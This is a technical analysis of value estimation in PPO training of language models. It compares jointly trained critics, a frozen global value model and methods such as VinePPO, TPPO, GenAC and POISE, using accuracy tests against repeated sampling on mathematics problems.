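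RewardBench contains only finished answers, so it can't show whether the GVM's values for individual tokens are correct. Huang and colleagues nevertheless state that the GVM gives "more accurate supervision at the token level" than a reward model's single score. The GVM's supervision is more detailed, since a reward model gives no token-level values.

### Errors inherited from the reward model

Since the reward model matched the GVM on average, it was probably not a hopeless source of training scores. But UltraFeedback pairs differ from RewardBench pairs, and the reward model's accuracy on them could be well above or below 68%. Suppose the reward model ranks a pair correctly with probability $p$, and the critic agrees with the reward model with probability $a$. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the critic's accuracy is

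$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-a)$$

because the critic is right when both models are right and also when it disagrees with a wrong reward model. With $p$ = 0.70, the Llama critic's 60.6% implies that it agrees with its reward model on about 77% of pairs. With $p$ = 0.65, the agreement rises to 85%. In the latter case the critic would have learned the reward model's ranking fairly well, and much of its shortfall would come from the reward model.

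This inheritance lowers the critic's measured accuracy, but the Mistral results suggest that it doesn't fully explain the gap. The Mistral GVM also learned through a reward model, UltraRM, and still beat the critic by 6.9 points. The paper isn't explicit about whether PPO used the same reward model in that experiment. If it did, the reward model's errors would have affected both the GVM and the critic, so they can't explain the gap on their own. The version trained on preference labels would have led by about 10 points.

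Huang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that training a reward model and then deriving values from it is "informationally equivalent" to fitting a value model to the same preferences. If they are right, the critic's deficit must come from how it used the preference information, not from a lack of it. However, the argument assumes that both methods produce accurate values, with the same bound on their error, so it can't explain why one did worse.

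A joint critic doesn't have to reproduce every mistake in its training scores either. *VRPO* (2026) adds losses based on a frozen language model's entropy and perplexity, and an information bottleneck that limits how much the value model can pass on from its input. These are meant to help the value model filter out noise in the rewards. *VRPO* reports better results than PPO and GRPO on dialogue, mathematics and science questions, with both model-based and rule-based rewards. These results measure the policy's performance, not value accuracy, but they suggest that a critic's design affects how much reward noise reaches training.

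### Settings the paper leaves open

The PPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, but the paper doesn't specify whether the critic's target included the KL penalty. If it did, an answer whose log ratios add up to 10, for example, would lose 0.5 points of return. Only a difference in penalty between the two answers in a pair could cause ranking mistakes. These mistakes would lower the critic's accuracy, probably by a small amount.

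Huang and colleagues could say that PPO critics normally have this disadvantage, so the comparison reflects real use. They could also measure the effect easily by reporting a PPO critic's pair accuracy across the range of KL coefficients they already tried when training policies with the GVM (0.01, 0.05 and 0.10).

They also don't state which λ PPO used or what weights the critic started from. Both choices had large effects in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, and a bad choice here would make the critic less accurate than joint training alone would. This is probably less of a problem here, because PPO's answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, far shorter than those mathematical derivations, and the critic's starting weights made little difference to the final policy in Zheng and colleagues' chat experiments. The chat result is limited evidence about the critic's accuracy, though,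 because a policy can do well even when its critic's value estimates are mediocre.

### Was the critic ever better?

Huang and colleagues report the critic's accuracy only at convergence. Their term "critic drift" suggests that the value model becomes less accurate during training, but a single measurement can't show whether it does.

The critic's 60.6% accuracy could reflect either a fall or a rise during PPO, depending on its starting weights. If the critic began as a copy of the reward model, it may have ranked finished answers nearly as well as the reward model did, then lost accuracy as PPO trained it on the policy's returns. If it began as the supervised model with a random output layer, it started near 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, and PPO produced all of its ranking ability.

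Testing the critic at convergence is defensible and even somewhat favors the critic, because by then it has had the most training and should lag only slightly behind the policy.

Two further runs would do much to show whether the changing policy explains the critic's lower accuracy. One would measure pair accuracy at regular intervals during PPO to see whether it rises or falls. The other would train a critic on the same number of answers from a fixed policy. If that critic also scored around 60%, the changing policy couldn't be the main cause, and narrow data, the reward model or the test itself would be more likely causes. If it scored close to 68%, Huang and colleagues' explanation would have the direct support it now lacks.

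## Jointly trained critics measured against repeated sampling

In repeated sampling, the current policy finishes the same prefix many times. This tests what PPO needs from a critic more directly than pair accuracy does. Jointly trained critics do badly on this stricter test on mathematics problems. Standard critics also do badly when researchers freeze the policy, so changes in the policy can't be the whole explanation.

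The mathematics tests avoid some complications of Huang and colleagues' comparison. A program gives each finished answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, so a reward model's mistakes can't affect the critic. The teams also kept the KL penalty out of the reward. The value of a prefix is then the probability that the policy will finish it correctly. The results may not carry over to open-ended chat, where answers are usually shorter and scores aren't simply right or wrong.

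### How precise the test is

If a prefix has true value $V$ and the policy finishes it $n$ times, the share of correct answers has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}}$$

The error is largest at $V$ = 0.5. With 256 continuations it is about 0.03 there, and about 0.02 at a value of 0.1 or 0.9. A critic that is off by 0.2 at some prefix will therefore stand out, while a gap of 0.02 could be sampling noise.

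This precision is expensive. Checking ten points in one answer takes 2,560 further continuations, so researchers apply the test to samples of prefixes.

### Critics trained on competition mathematics

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, ran the test on DeepSeekMath 7B, a language model pretrained on mathematical text, during PPO training on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They split each answer into reasoning steps, roughly a sentence or a line each, and estimated the value at every step from 256 continuations. They used λ = 1, which had worked best in their earlier search over PPO's settings, so reward decay couldn't have distorted the critic's targets.

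A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the repeated-sampling estimate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose gradually to about 65%. Some of its errors were serious, such as high predictions for prefixes that the policy almost never finished correctly.

Noise in the reference estimates explains little of the shortfall. A perfect prediction would fall within 0.05 of a 256-sample estimate 89% of the time when the true value is 0.5, and 99% of the time when it is 0.1 or 0.9.

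The 65% figure may overstate how well the critic estimates values. VinePPO, the team's own method, replaces the critic with the average reward of nine continuations, and these averages were correct 70–90% of the time. An average of nine outcomes is so coarse that, at a true value of 0.5, the closest it can get is 0.44 or 0.56, which would usually count as wrong. For nine samples to do so well, most prefixes must have had values very close to 0 or 1. The critic was therefore wrong at least a third of the time even though the policy's success or failure was nearly certain from most prefixes.

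The critic was worse at comparing possible next steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest estimated value. The critic's accuracy stayed near 20%, the rate expected from random choice, for most of training and improved only slightly. Choosing by the nine-sample averages identified the best step with high accuracy, so the steps differed enough to tell apart.

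The critic's error also grew over the course of the answer. The team suggests that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorized examples there, whereas later steps are more varied. The same pattern would appear if the critic's predictions varied too little between steps. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time and the critic predicts 0.5 at every prefix. The prediction is right at the prompt but wrong by 0.5 at the end, when the outcome is settled. Li and colleagues argue that a shared target pushes the critic towards uniform predictions, which would have this effect.

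### Why explained variance was still high

The same critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues cite as evidence that they were well trained. The formula is

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_s \big(V(s) - \widehat{V}(s)\big)^2}{\sum_s \big(V(s) - \bar{V}\big)^2}$$

where $\widehat{V}$ is the critic's prediction and $\bar{V}$ is the average of the true values. The team used repeated-sampling estimates for $V$, not the outcomes of single answers. Unlike the usual version of the measure, this one also penalizes a critic that is too low everywhere by the same amount. The high figure is therefore a real achievement, but it measures how well the critic separates prefixes with very different values.

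If half the prefixes had values near 0 and half had values near 1, the variance of the true values would be about 0.25. A critic with an explained variance of 0.8 would have a mean squared error of one fifth of that, or 0.05, so its typical error would be about 0.22.

An example with made-up numbers shows how all these results can occur together. Suppose the average value of the possible next steps has a variance of 0.10 across prefixes, and the values of the steps at any one prefix have a variance of 0.005 around their average. A critic that predicts the exact prefix average for every next step explains 0.10/0.105, or 95%, of the variance. If the step values are normally distributed around that average, only 52% of the critic's predictions are within 0.05 of the true value. Because it gives all the next steps at a prefix the same value, it can only choose among them at random, so it picks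 the best of five 20% of the time.

Much of the spread in values comes from differences in problem difficulty, which a critic can learn to recognize from the prompt. Credit for individual steps depends on small differences in value within one answer, and these hardly affect explained variance.

### Whether the value is rising or falling

Wang and colleagues tested those small differences more directly during PPO training of Qwen3-8B-Base. At five checkpoints, the policy wrote eight answers to each of the same 64 problems. The team estimated the value at nine points in each answer, from 10% to 90% of its length, using 128 continuations per point. They then checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the estimate between neighbouring points.

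Agreement fell from 50.34% at the first checkpoint to 45.91% at the last. In one answer, the policy correctly reached sin² x = 0, then falsely claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. Its success rate fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

The critic could barely predict the direction of change at the first checkpoint, so the decline does not mean it lost much ability. The later figure also comes from a different and possibly harder set of comparisons. The test leaves out pairs of points with no measured change, and the share of pairs that remained fell from 67.5% to 48.6%, presumably because more answers had become certain to succeed or certain to fail.

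A critic can score below 50% without having learned the direction of change backwards. When a policy usually succeeds, the value along an answer can rise in many small steps and fall in a few large ones. A critic whose predictions drifted down slightly as the answer got longer would then be wrong more than half the time.

These results are consistent with the rising accuracy in the *VinePPO* tests, because a critic can get closer to the true values and still misjudge whether they rise or fall. If the value rises from 0.80 to 0.84 and the critic predicts 0.83 and then 0.82, both predictions are within 0.05 of the true value, but the critic wrongly predicts a fall. As a policy becomes more predictable, more of its prefixes have values near 0 or 1, and a critic can match those just by learning which answers are already settled. The direction test discards many of these cases. The experiments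 also differed in other ways. For example, Kazemnejad and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Wang and colleagues allowed 8,192.

### The same tests with a frozen policy

Wang and colleagues also ran the direction test with a fixed policy, and a standard critic trained with squared error did no better than guessing. They repeated the test with a critic trained with cross-entropy, a loss designed for predicting probabilities, and with their own TPPO critic, which builds up its predictions over the course of the answer.

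| Critic | Agreement on direction (%) | Agreement where the change exceeds its standard error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7 | 51.1 |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7 | 53.9 |

The 95% intervals for the standard critics all include 50%, and even the TPPO critic is right only slightly more than half the time. Counting only the clearer changes barely raises the scores, so noise in the estimates doesn't explain why they are so low.

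In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the errors instead. They froze Qwen3-8B-Base and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its success rate. For each size, they tuned the learning rate and the amount of training, and trained ten critics with different random seeds. The test set had 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, with 16 continuations per prefix.

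Critics of every size ended up with similar errors, and the errors varied sharply between seeds. Having more than 20 times as many parameters did not reliably make a critic better at predicting the policy's success.

The remaining errors were large. In a related test on the same kind of problems, Shan and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.067 for a standard critic estimating the values of a fixed policy. The reference estimates are noisy because they use only 16 continuations, but this noise adds at most 0.016 to the figure. The critic's typical error was therefore at least 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

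This error is about as large as the one implied by the explained variance in the *VinePPO* runs, where the policy was changing. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differed, but it suggests that much of a critic's error on mathematics is present even when the policy is fixed.

The frozen tests don't rule out every part of Huang and colleagues' explanation. A critic trained on one policy's answers still learns from a narrow range of examples, whether or not the policy changes. When Shan and colleagues tested their critics on other sets of problems, the standard critic's mean squared error nearly doubled on MATH-500, from 0.067 to 0.131, but fell slightly on AIME 2024 and on graduate-level science questions. These lower errors don't necessarily mean better predictions, because the error also depends on how much the true values vary. If the policy fails almost every problem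 in a set, a critic can achieve a low error by always predicting failure.

### Is a single pass enough to predict success?

Shan and colleagues argue that part of the problem is the critic's design. A standard critic reads a prefix and estimates its value in a single pass, but predicting whether a half-finished derivation will succeed may require working through the remaining steps one after another.

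They support this with results from complexity theory. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The class TC⁰ contains only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if they answer in a single pass. Earlier work constructed decision problems in which computing the value function is as hard as any problem in P. If P is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists believe, no single-pass critic can represent all of these value functions exactly, however many parameters it has. A model that writes out intermediate reasoning can exceed this limit.

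The theory fits the flat results across model sizes, but it is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that prefixes of mathematics answers are among the hard cases, and PPO doesn't need exact values. The constructed examples also use the value under the best possible policy, while a critic has to predict the value under the current one.

Limited data could produce the same flat results, because each answer gives only one outcome. The standard critics trained for 100 or 200 steps, and the dataset had 12,800 problems, enough for 100 steps without repeating a problem. A larger network trained on the same noisy outcomes might well predict no better than a small one.

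The variation between seeds also fits poorly with the theory that the network couldn't represent the value function. If that were the whole problem, every run should get stuck at a similar error. Large differences between otherwise identical runs suggest that training often failed to find the best critic the network could represent. Shan and colleagues also say that expressiveness is only part of the difficulty.

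Their best evidence comes from a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a value. When they repeated the frozen-policy experiment, this generative critic had a lower error at every model size. Its error fell steadily as the model grew and varied much less between seeds.

Unlike a standard critic, the generative critic was also first trained on reasoning examples written by GPT-5 and given information about the policy in its prompt. Neither difference seems to account for the whole improvement. The generative critic's final mean squared error was 0.051 with both, 0.056 without the GPT-5 examples and 0.058 without the policy information, compared with 0.067 for the standard critic. The generative critic also keeps the language model's original output layer, whereas a standard critic has to learn a new one. The experiments don't separate this advantage from the benefit of reasoning.

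The extra reasoning probably helps, but a lack of it may not be the main fault in ordinary critics, because the TPPO critic also improved on a standard critic and still predicts in a single pass.

### What accurate values are worth

*VinePPO* gives some idea of how much PPO could gain from better value estimates. When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with averages over nine samples, DeepSeekMath 7B matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in 2.8 times fewer steps. Each step took up to twice as long, but the total time was about 1.5 times shorter. The smaller RhoMath 1.1B matched PPO's best accuracy in nine times fewer steps and a third of the time.

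The VinePPO paper describes value estimation as the only difference between VinePPO and PPO, but the advantage formula also differs. With λ = 1, PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the final reward. VinePPO subtracts the value before a step from the value after it, so random variation in the later steps does not affect the advantage. PPO could use the same formula by setting λ to 0 and treating each reasoning step as one action, but an inaccurate critic would then bias the update. Some of VinePPO's gain therefore comes from a less noisy formula that accurate values make safe to use.

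The comparison also suggests that standard critics struggle with varied answers. When Kazemnejad and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes the policy's choices more random, VinePPO learned faster, but PPO didn't benefit and became unstable at the highest setting. The added variety seems to have made values harder for the critic to estimate during training, though broader data would presumably help a critic judge unfamiliar answers.

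### TPPO

The critic in TPPO, short for tracking-value PPO, starts from a fact about probabilities. For a fixed policy and a 0-or-1 reward $R$, Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that each token changes the log-odds of success by

$$\log\frac{V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})}{1 - V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V^{\pi}(s_t)}{1 - V^{\pi}(s_t)} = \log \frac{P_\pi(a_t \mid s_t, R = 1)}{P_\pi(a_t \mid s_t, R = 0)}$$

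The right-hand side compares how often the token appears in answers that succeed and in answers that fail. In the multiplication example, policy A writes "4" in every successful answer and in one of every 16 failed answers. Writing "4" therefore multiplies the odds of success by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, and the value rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

A standard critic outputs each value separately. The TPPO critic outputs a number $f_\phi$ at each position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability:

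$$\widehat{V}_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

TPPO uses the same training data as standard PPO, one outcome per answer. In a standard critic, the output at a position gets a direct training signal only from the error at that position, whereas in TPPO it also gets one from the error at every later position, because it contributes to those predictions too. Training doesn't force the learned numbers to match the true log ratios, but the prediction now changes from one position to the next only through the latest token's number.

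The gains in policy performance were large. These are average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems:

| Starting model | Answers per problem in training | PPO (%) | GRPO (%) | TPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4 | not reported | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0 | not reported | 64.1 |

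On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family, TPPO beat PPO by a smaller margin, 3.6 points, and beat GRPO by less than a point.

TPPO's critic also tracked the direction of value changes better than PPO's during joint training. At the last four checkpoints, its agreement with repeated sampling was 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points higher. PPO's critic scored 45.9% at the last checkpoint, and adding TPPO's gain there gives about 52.7%, the same as the TPPO critic's score with a frozen policy. PPO's critic scored 50.5% with a frozen policy, so joint training may have made it somewhat worse, but it does not seem to have harmed the TPPO critic.

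It isn't obvious why such a modest improvement in direction would raise test scores by 7 to 10 points. The main experiments used λ = 1, where critic errors add noise to the policy's updates but don't bias them. Greater overall accuracy in the values probably contributed, since TPPO's predictions on AIME problems were closer than PPO's to the repeated-sampling estimates at every position tested. TPPO's error still grew towards the end of an answer, as PPO's did.

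Keeping predictions between 0 and 1 may also have helped TPPO. Wang and colleagues report that its advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's at the last four checkpoints. When predictions stay within that range, the advantage at λ = 1 is positive after a success and negative after a failure. A standard critic can predict 1.05, which makes the advantage negative even after a success. Much of the improvement in signs could therefore come from this limit rather than from better tracking.

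The ablations suggest that no single change is enough to match TPPO. A standard critic with cross-entropy and bounded predictions did better than ordinary PPO but worse than TPPO. When the critic summed its outputs but was trained with squared error, performance deteriorated early, and the policy ended up well below the other variants.

### A critic that reasons

Shan and colleagues trained their generative critic jointly with the policy in a method called generative actor-critic (GenAC). They divide each answer into segments of about 120 tokens. After each segment, the critic writes a short analysis and estimates the policy's chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the training code divides by 10.

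The critic also learns by reinforcement learning. If the policy's final reward is $r$ and the critic predicted $\hat v$, the critic's reward is $1 - (r - \hat v)^2$. A prediction of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.84 if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong. The critic's average reward is highest when its prediction equals the policy's true success rate, which is also the target for a critic trained by regression.

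The team also tested whether critics could pick the best of several possible next segments, using 32 continuations to estimate the value of each:

| Segments to choose from | Random choice (%) | Standard critic (%) | Generative critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

As the number of segments to choose from grows, the standard critic's accuracy falls, but proportionally less than that of random choice. The critic is 1.2 times as accurate as random choice with two segments and 1.6 times as accurate with eight. Shan and colleagues nevertheless say that it quickly approaches chance. It is weak at choosing next steps, but clearly better than the near-chance critic in the *VinePPO* test. Longer segments may make the task easier, because their values can differ more.

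GenAC improved policy performance much less than TPPO did, though its baseline was stronger. It averaged 51.9% on six sets of mathematics problems. VC-PPO, which pretrains a standard critic, averaged 50.4% in the main comparison, and GRPO averaged 50.2%. Two more VC-PPO runs scored 51.2% and 50.9%, raising VC-PPO's average to 50.9% and reducing GenAC's lead over it to about one point.

Shan and colleagues describe GenAC as clearly distinguished from both baselines, but they report only one GenAC run. Compared with VC-PPO's average over three runs, GenAC did better on three of the six test sets and worse on the other three. Its overall lead came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where it was 3 to 4 points ahead. The team reports that the lead grew during training, which makes a real benefit plausible, but one run can't establish its size. GenAC also needs about 2.1 times as much computation per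 iteration as standard PPO.

### Cheaper critics

If a 14-billion-parameter critic is no more accurate than one with 0.6 billion, developers could save a lot by using the smaller one. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), or AsyPPO, uses small "mini-critics" for language-model reasoning. Shan and colleagues class it with methods that make better use of a value model's predictions rather than making them more accurate.

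*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, a method that uses no separate critic network. A linear regression, called a probe, predicts the policy's success rate on a problem. The probe's inputs are numbers the policy already computes while processing an answer, namely its internal states near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, and measures of its uncertainty about its tokens. POISE predicts one value for the whole prompt, so it can't give different credit to different steps.

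A baseline mustn't depend on the tokens it helps to evaluate, so an answer's baseline shouldn't use that answer's own internal states. POISE therefore samples two answers to each problem and uses the states from one to predict the baseline for the other. In an experiment on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 50.1%. A version that used each answer's own states scored 40.7%, worse than the 47.5% for a version that used only the prompt.

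PPO with a full-size critic scored 49.3% in the same experiment, 0.8 points below POISE. The gap is small, but POISE did at least as well without training a second language model. When trained on six kinds of task, including code and logic puzzles, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% with POISE and 56.8% with DAPO, which doesn't use a critic. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO averaged 49.9% with POISE and 48.0% with DAPO.

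Choi and colleagues also tested whether the probe in POISE stays accurate as the policy changes. Every 40 steps, they compared its predictions with the average reward of eight answers per problem. Both the average error and the correlation stayed stable as the policy improved. The probe trains alongside the policy on recent answers, as a PPO critic does, so joint training alone doesn't make an estimator lose accuracy.

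The probe has an easier task than a PPO critic because it predicts only the success rate for the whole problem. It is also easier to keep accurate as the policy changes, because its inputs come from the current policy and change with it, and a linear regression is quick to refit on recent answers. A standard critic's only input is the text of the prefix, and updating it means adjusting a whole network.

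## Whether a frozen value model can stand in for the current policy's values

The probe in POISE can follow a changing policy because it reads that policy's internal states and keeps training. A frozen value model does neither. Huang and colleagues argue that it can replace the critic anyway, in three steps:

- People supply no new judgements during PPO. The critic learns from a fixed reward model, so it adds no information about what people prefer.
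- In open-ended tasks, the reward for an answer hardly depends on which policy wrote it.
- One value model, fitted in advance to preference data, can therefore guide any policy.

The first two claims are reasonable for finished answers, but PPO uses the critic to evaluate unfinished ones, so the argument has to hold for those too.

### The equivalence lemma

Huang and colleagues support their conclusion with a lemma. They assume that a reward model's error is at most $\epsilon_R$, that the global value model (GVM) is within $\epsilon_Q$ of the policy's true action values, and that no further true rewards arrive. Policy gradients computed from the two models then differ by a bounded amount, which shrinks to zero as both errors do.

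The proof first converts the reward model $R_\phi$ into action values for the current policy $\pi_\theta$, using the Bellman equation:

$$\widetilde{Q}^{R}(s, a) = R_\phi(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\widetilde{Q}^{R}(s', a')\big]$$

With one final reward and no discount, the solution is the average reward-model score of the answers that $\pi_\theta$ would write from that point. Huang and colleagues assume that this solution is within $\epsilon_{R2Q}$ of the true action value $Q^\pi$. They then put both sets of action values into the same policy-gradient formula with the same baseline. The baseline cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other, and the triangle inequality gives

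$$|A_R - A_Q| = |\widetilde{Q}^{R} - Q_\psi| \le |\widetilde{Q}^{R} - Q^\pi| + |Q^\pi - Q_\psi| \le \epsilon_{R2Q} + \epsilon_Q$$

where $Q_\psi$ is the GVM. If the advantages are close, so are the gradients.

This step is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Two estimates that are both close to the current policy's values must be close to each other. The lemma does not establish whether preference data can produce a value model that is close to those values, which is the question at issue. Huang and colleagues list bounded error among their method's assumptions when they discuss its limitations.

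The triangle inequality also limits how small $\epsilon_Q$ can be. If a frozen model makes a single prediction $v$ for a prefix, and the prefix has different values under policies A and B, then

$$\max\big(|v - V^A|,\; |v - V^B|\big) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,|V^A - V^B|$$

For the multiplication prefix, worth 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B, the best single estimate is 0.4, which is off by 0.2 for both. A model can avoid this error only if its input identifies the policy generating the answer. Huang and colleagues' formal definition includes such an input, a set of sample answers $\tau$, and the proof merges $\tau$ into the state to simplify the notation. The lemma can therefore apply to a changing policy, but only if $\tau$ changes with the policy and the model uses it well.

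The error bound also applies to the offline data, whereas the policy gradient averages over prefixes from the current policy. Suppose $\epsilon_Q$ is an average, and the GVM is off by 0.5 on 1% of the dataset's prefixes and exact on the rest. Its average error is 0.005 on the dataset, but rises to 0.2 if those prefixes come to make up 40% of the ones the policy generates. The proof requires the policy to stay within the range of the dataset, but a policy can meet that condition and still generate these prefixes far more often than they appear in the dataset.

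Even a small error can matter, because single tokens usually change the value very little. Over an answer sampled from the policy, the expected squared changes in value add up to the variance of the return, which is at most 0.25 for a 0-or-1 reward. In a 500-token answer, the typical change per token is therefore at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.02. An error of 0.05 that varies from one candidate token to the next could easily reverse their ranking.

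### What fresh answers add

With a single final reward and no KL penalty, the value of a prefix is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid s)\, r(x, y)$$

where the sum runs over all the ways the answer could end. Preference data informs the reward $r$, but the probabilities come from the policy. In principle, developers could compute the sum from the policy's weights, but in practice they have to estimate it from sampled answers.

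Those samples can be informative without any new human judgement. Suppose a program checks 100 continuations of the multiplication prefix from each of two policies. Policy A gets about 20 right and policy B about 60, with standard errors of 4 or 5, so the difference is much larger than the sampling error. Fresh answers also show a single policy's success rate rising during training, while the rule for marking answers stays the same.

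The Bellman equation in Huang and colleagues' proof contains the current policy, so every policy update changes the action values derived from the same fixed rewards, and the critic has to re-estimate them. The proof therefore doesn't support the conclusion, which Huang and colleagues draw for both frozen reward models and frozen value models, that a frozen reward model gives gradients that stay constant during training.

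A critic can't correct the reward model. If the reward model overrates long answers, scoring more answers with it won't reveal the mistake, and a perfect critic would predict the inflated scores. This limits how much an accurate critic helps in open-ended tasks. The critic is still useful, though, because PPO needs an estimate of how the policy's next token affects the score.

Huang and colleagues suggest periodically refreshing the GVM with newly collected preferences. These would help correct mistakes about what people want. But to keep the GVM current with the policy, developers would need only fresh answers and the existing reward model, which are much cheaper than new preferences. Refreshing the GVM would sacrifice some of the simplicity that freezing it was meant to provide.

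### The same prefix from two models

*$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two models write equivalent openings but one is far more likely to finish correctly. The task is to find the minimum of $|z - 1 - i|$, rounded to an integer, for a complex number $z$ such that $z - 4/z$ is purely imaginary. A 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter one both work out that $z$ lies either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2. The larger model then notes that $1 + i$ is inside the circle and subtracts its distance from the centre, √2, from the radius. The smaller model switches to trigonometry and makes a mistake.

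Zhang and colleagues put the value of the shared opening at about 0 for the smaller model and about 1 for the larger one. They give no repeated-sampling figures for these values, and the real gap may be smaller. The correct minimum is 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which rounds to the expected answer of 1. A solution that leaves out the circle and uses only the imaginary axis gives a minimum of exactly 1, so a model can reach the expected answer by faulty reasoning. Even so, two models can differ in how well they finish the same text.

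A defender of policy-free values could reply that a prefix often reveals a good deal about its writer. Suppose policies A and B contributed equally to a dataset, and a stylistic habit makes one version of the multiplication prefix nine times as likely under B. The fitted value for that version is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, close to B's true value of 0.6. Short or formulaic openings, such as the one in Zhang and colleagues' example, reveal less about their writer. The dataset must also contain writers like the current policy, and PPO may produce a policy that writes in a familiar style but finishes its answers better than any writer in the dataset.

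The second premise is more plausible for values in ordinary chat than in mathematics. Most competent models can probably finish a condolence letter about equally well once it has a good opening, so the value of that opening would depend little on which model continued it. Huang and colleagues don't measure this. A direct test would have several models complete the same chat prefixes many times and compare the average rewards.

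### Is the global value model "policy-agnostic"?

Huang and colleagues' two descriptions of the GVM are hard to reconcile. In their method section, the GVM's predictions depend on the sample answers $\tau$, so the same prefix can have different values for different policies. In their discussion of the results, they call the GVM "policy-agnostic" and say this is why its estimates are more accurate.

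The term could mean that one network predicts values for many policies, taking information about each policy as input. That would fit the definition, but the input would have to change as the policy does. The term could also mean that the network makes the same prediction whichever policy generates the text. That fits the comparison with a critic tied to one policy, but such a network can't predict two policies' returns correctly where those returns differ.

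The experiments seem closer to the second meaning. Each training example the paper describes consists of a question, an answer and a score, with no separate set of sample answers. The GVM's sequence length was 1,024 tokens, the same as the limit for PPO's answers, which left little room for samples of a policy's other answers. The paper also says that the GVM needs about the same memory and training time as an ordinary reward model, and it reports no experiment that removes or varies $\tau$.

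One published example complicates this reading. In the Beijing example, both answers begin with the same four tokens, but the GVM's values for them differ:

| How the answer continues | "Be" | "ij" | "ing" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not an island" | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| "an island" | −0.09 | −0.25 | 0.18 | −0.62 |

A model that reads only the question and the answer so far should give the same values in both rows. Rescaling can't explain the difference, because it would preserve the order of the values, and "ij" has a higher value than "ing" in one row and a lower value in the other. The paper doesn't give enough detail to identify the cause. The GVM may have received different sample answers in the two cases. It may also have seen the later words, since the paper allows $\tau$ to be the same question-and-answer pair that the model is scoring. The numbers would then partly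 be scores for the whole answer rather than values of prefixes. Or the example may show fragments of longer answers whose earlier text differed.

### GPT-5 as a value model

Shan and colleagues tested how well GPT-5 could predict another model's success by reading its partial solutions. The policy was a fixed Qwen3-8B-Base. In one condition, the prompt included what they call in-context conditioning. It gave the policy's size and its average success rate, 0.29, and told the critic to infer the policy's abilities from the partial solution. They ran the same test on their own 8-billion-parameter generative critic at each stage of its training. These are the mean squared errors:

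| Critic | With policy information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| The same after training on GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same after further training on the policy's outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Even with the policy information, GPT-5's error was about two and a half times that of the fully trained critic. An ordinary single-pass critic also did much better than GPT-5. GPT-5 is far better at mathematics than an 8-billion-parameter model, but it hadn't learned from this policy's successes and failures, and Shan and colleagues attribute its poor estimates to this.

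The ablation suggests that a short description supplies only a little of the knowledge about a particular policy. Without the description, learning from outcomes cut the critic's error from 0.164 to 0.058. Adding the description to the fully trained critic cut the error only to 0.051. Some of the benefit of outcome training may have come from learning the task in general rather than learning about this particular policy.

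For GPT-5, much of the description's benefit could have come from the average success rate alone. GPT-5 may have judged the policy's chances partly by how easy it found the problems itself. If it had overestimated every value by 0.19, correcting this would reduce the mean squared error by 0.19², or about 0.036, which is roughly the improvement in the table. A constant error like this would do little harm in PPO, because it would act as a baseline. Shan and colleagues leave separating the effects of the prompt's parts to later work.

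GPT-5's result is only indirect evidence about the GVM. Shan and colleagues didn't train GPT-5 to predict outcomes for any policy, whereas the GVM learned from labelled answers by several models and might have learned something about how such models usually finish their answers. The result does show that being good at judging text isn't enough to predict how a particular policy will continue it.

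### One value model for many policies

Researchers outside language modelling had already built value functions that take a policy as input. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) represents a policy by its outputs on a set of test states, and *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2021) uses the policy's parameters. Feeding all of a language model's billions of parameters to a value model would be impractical.

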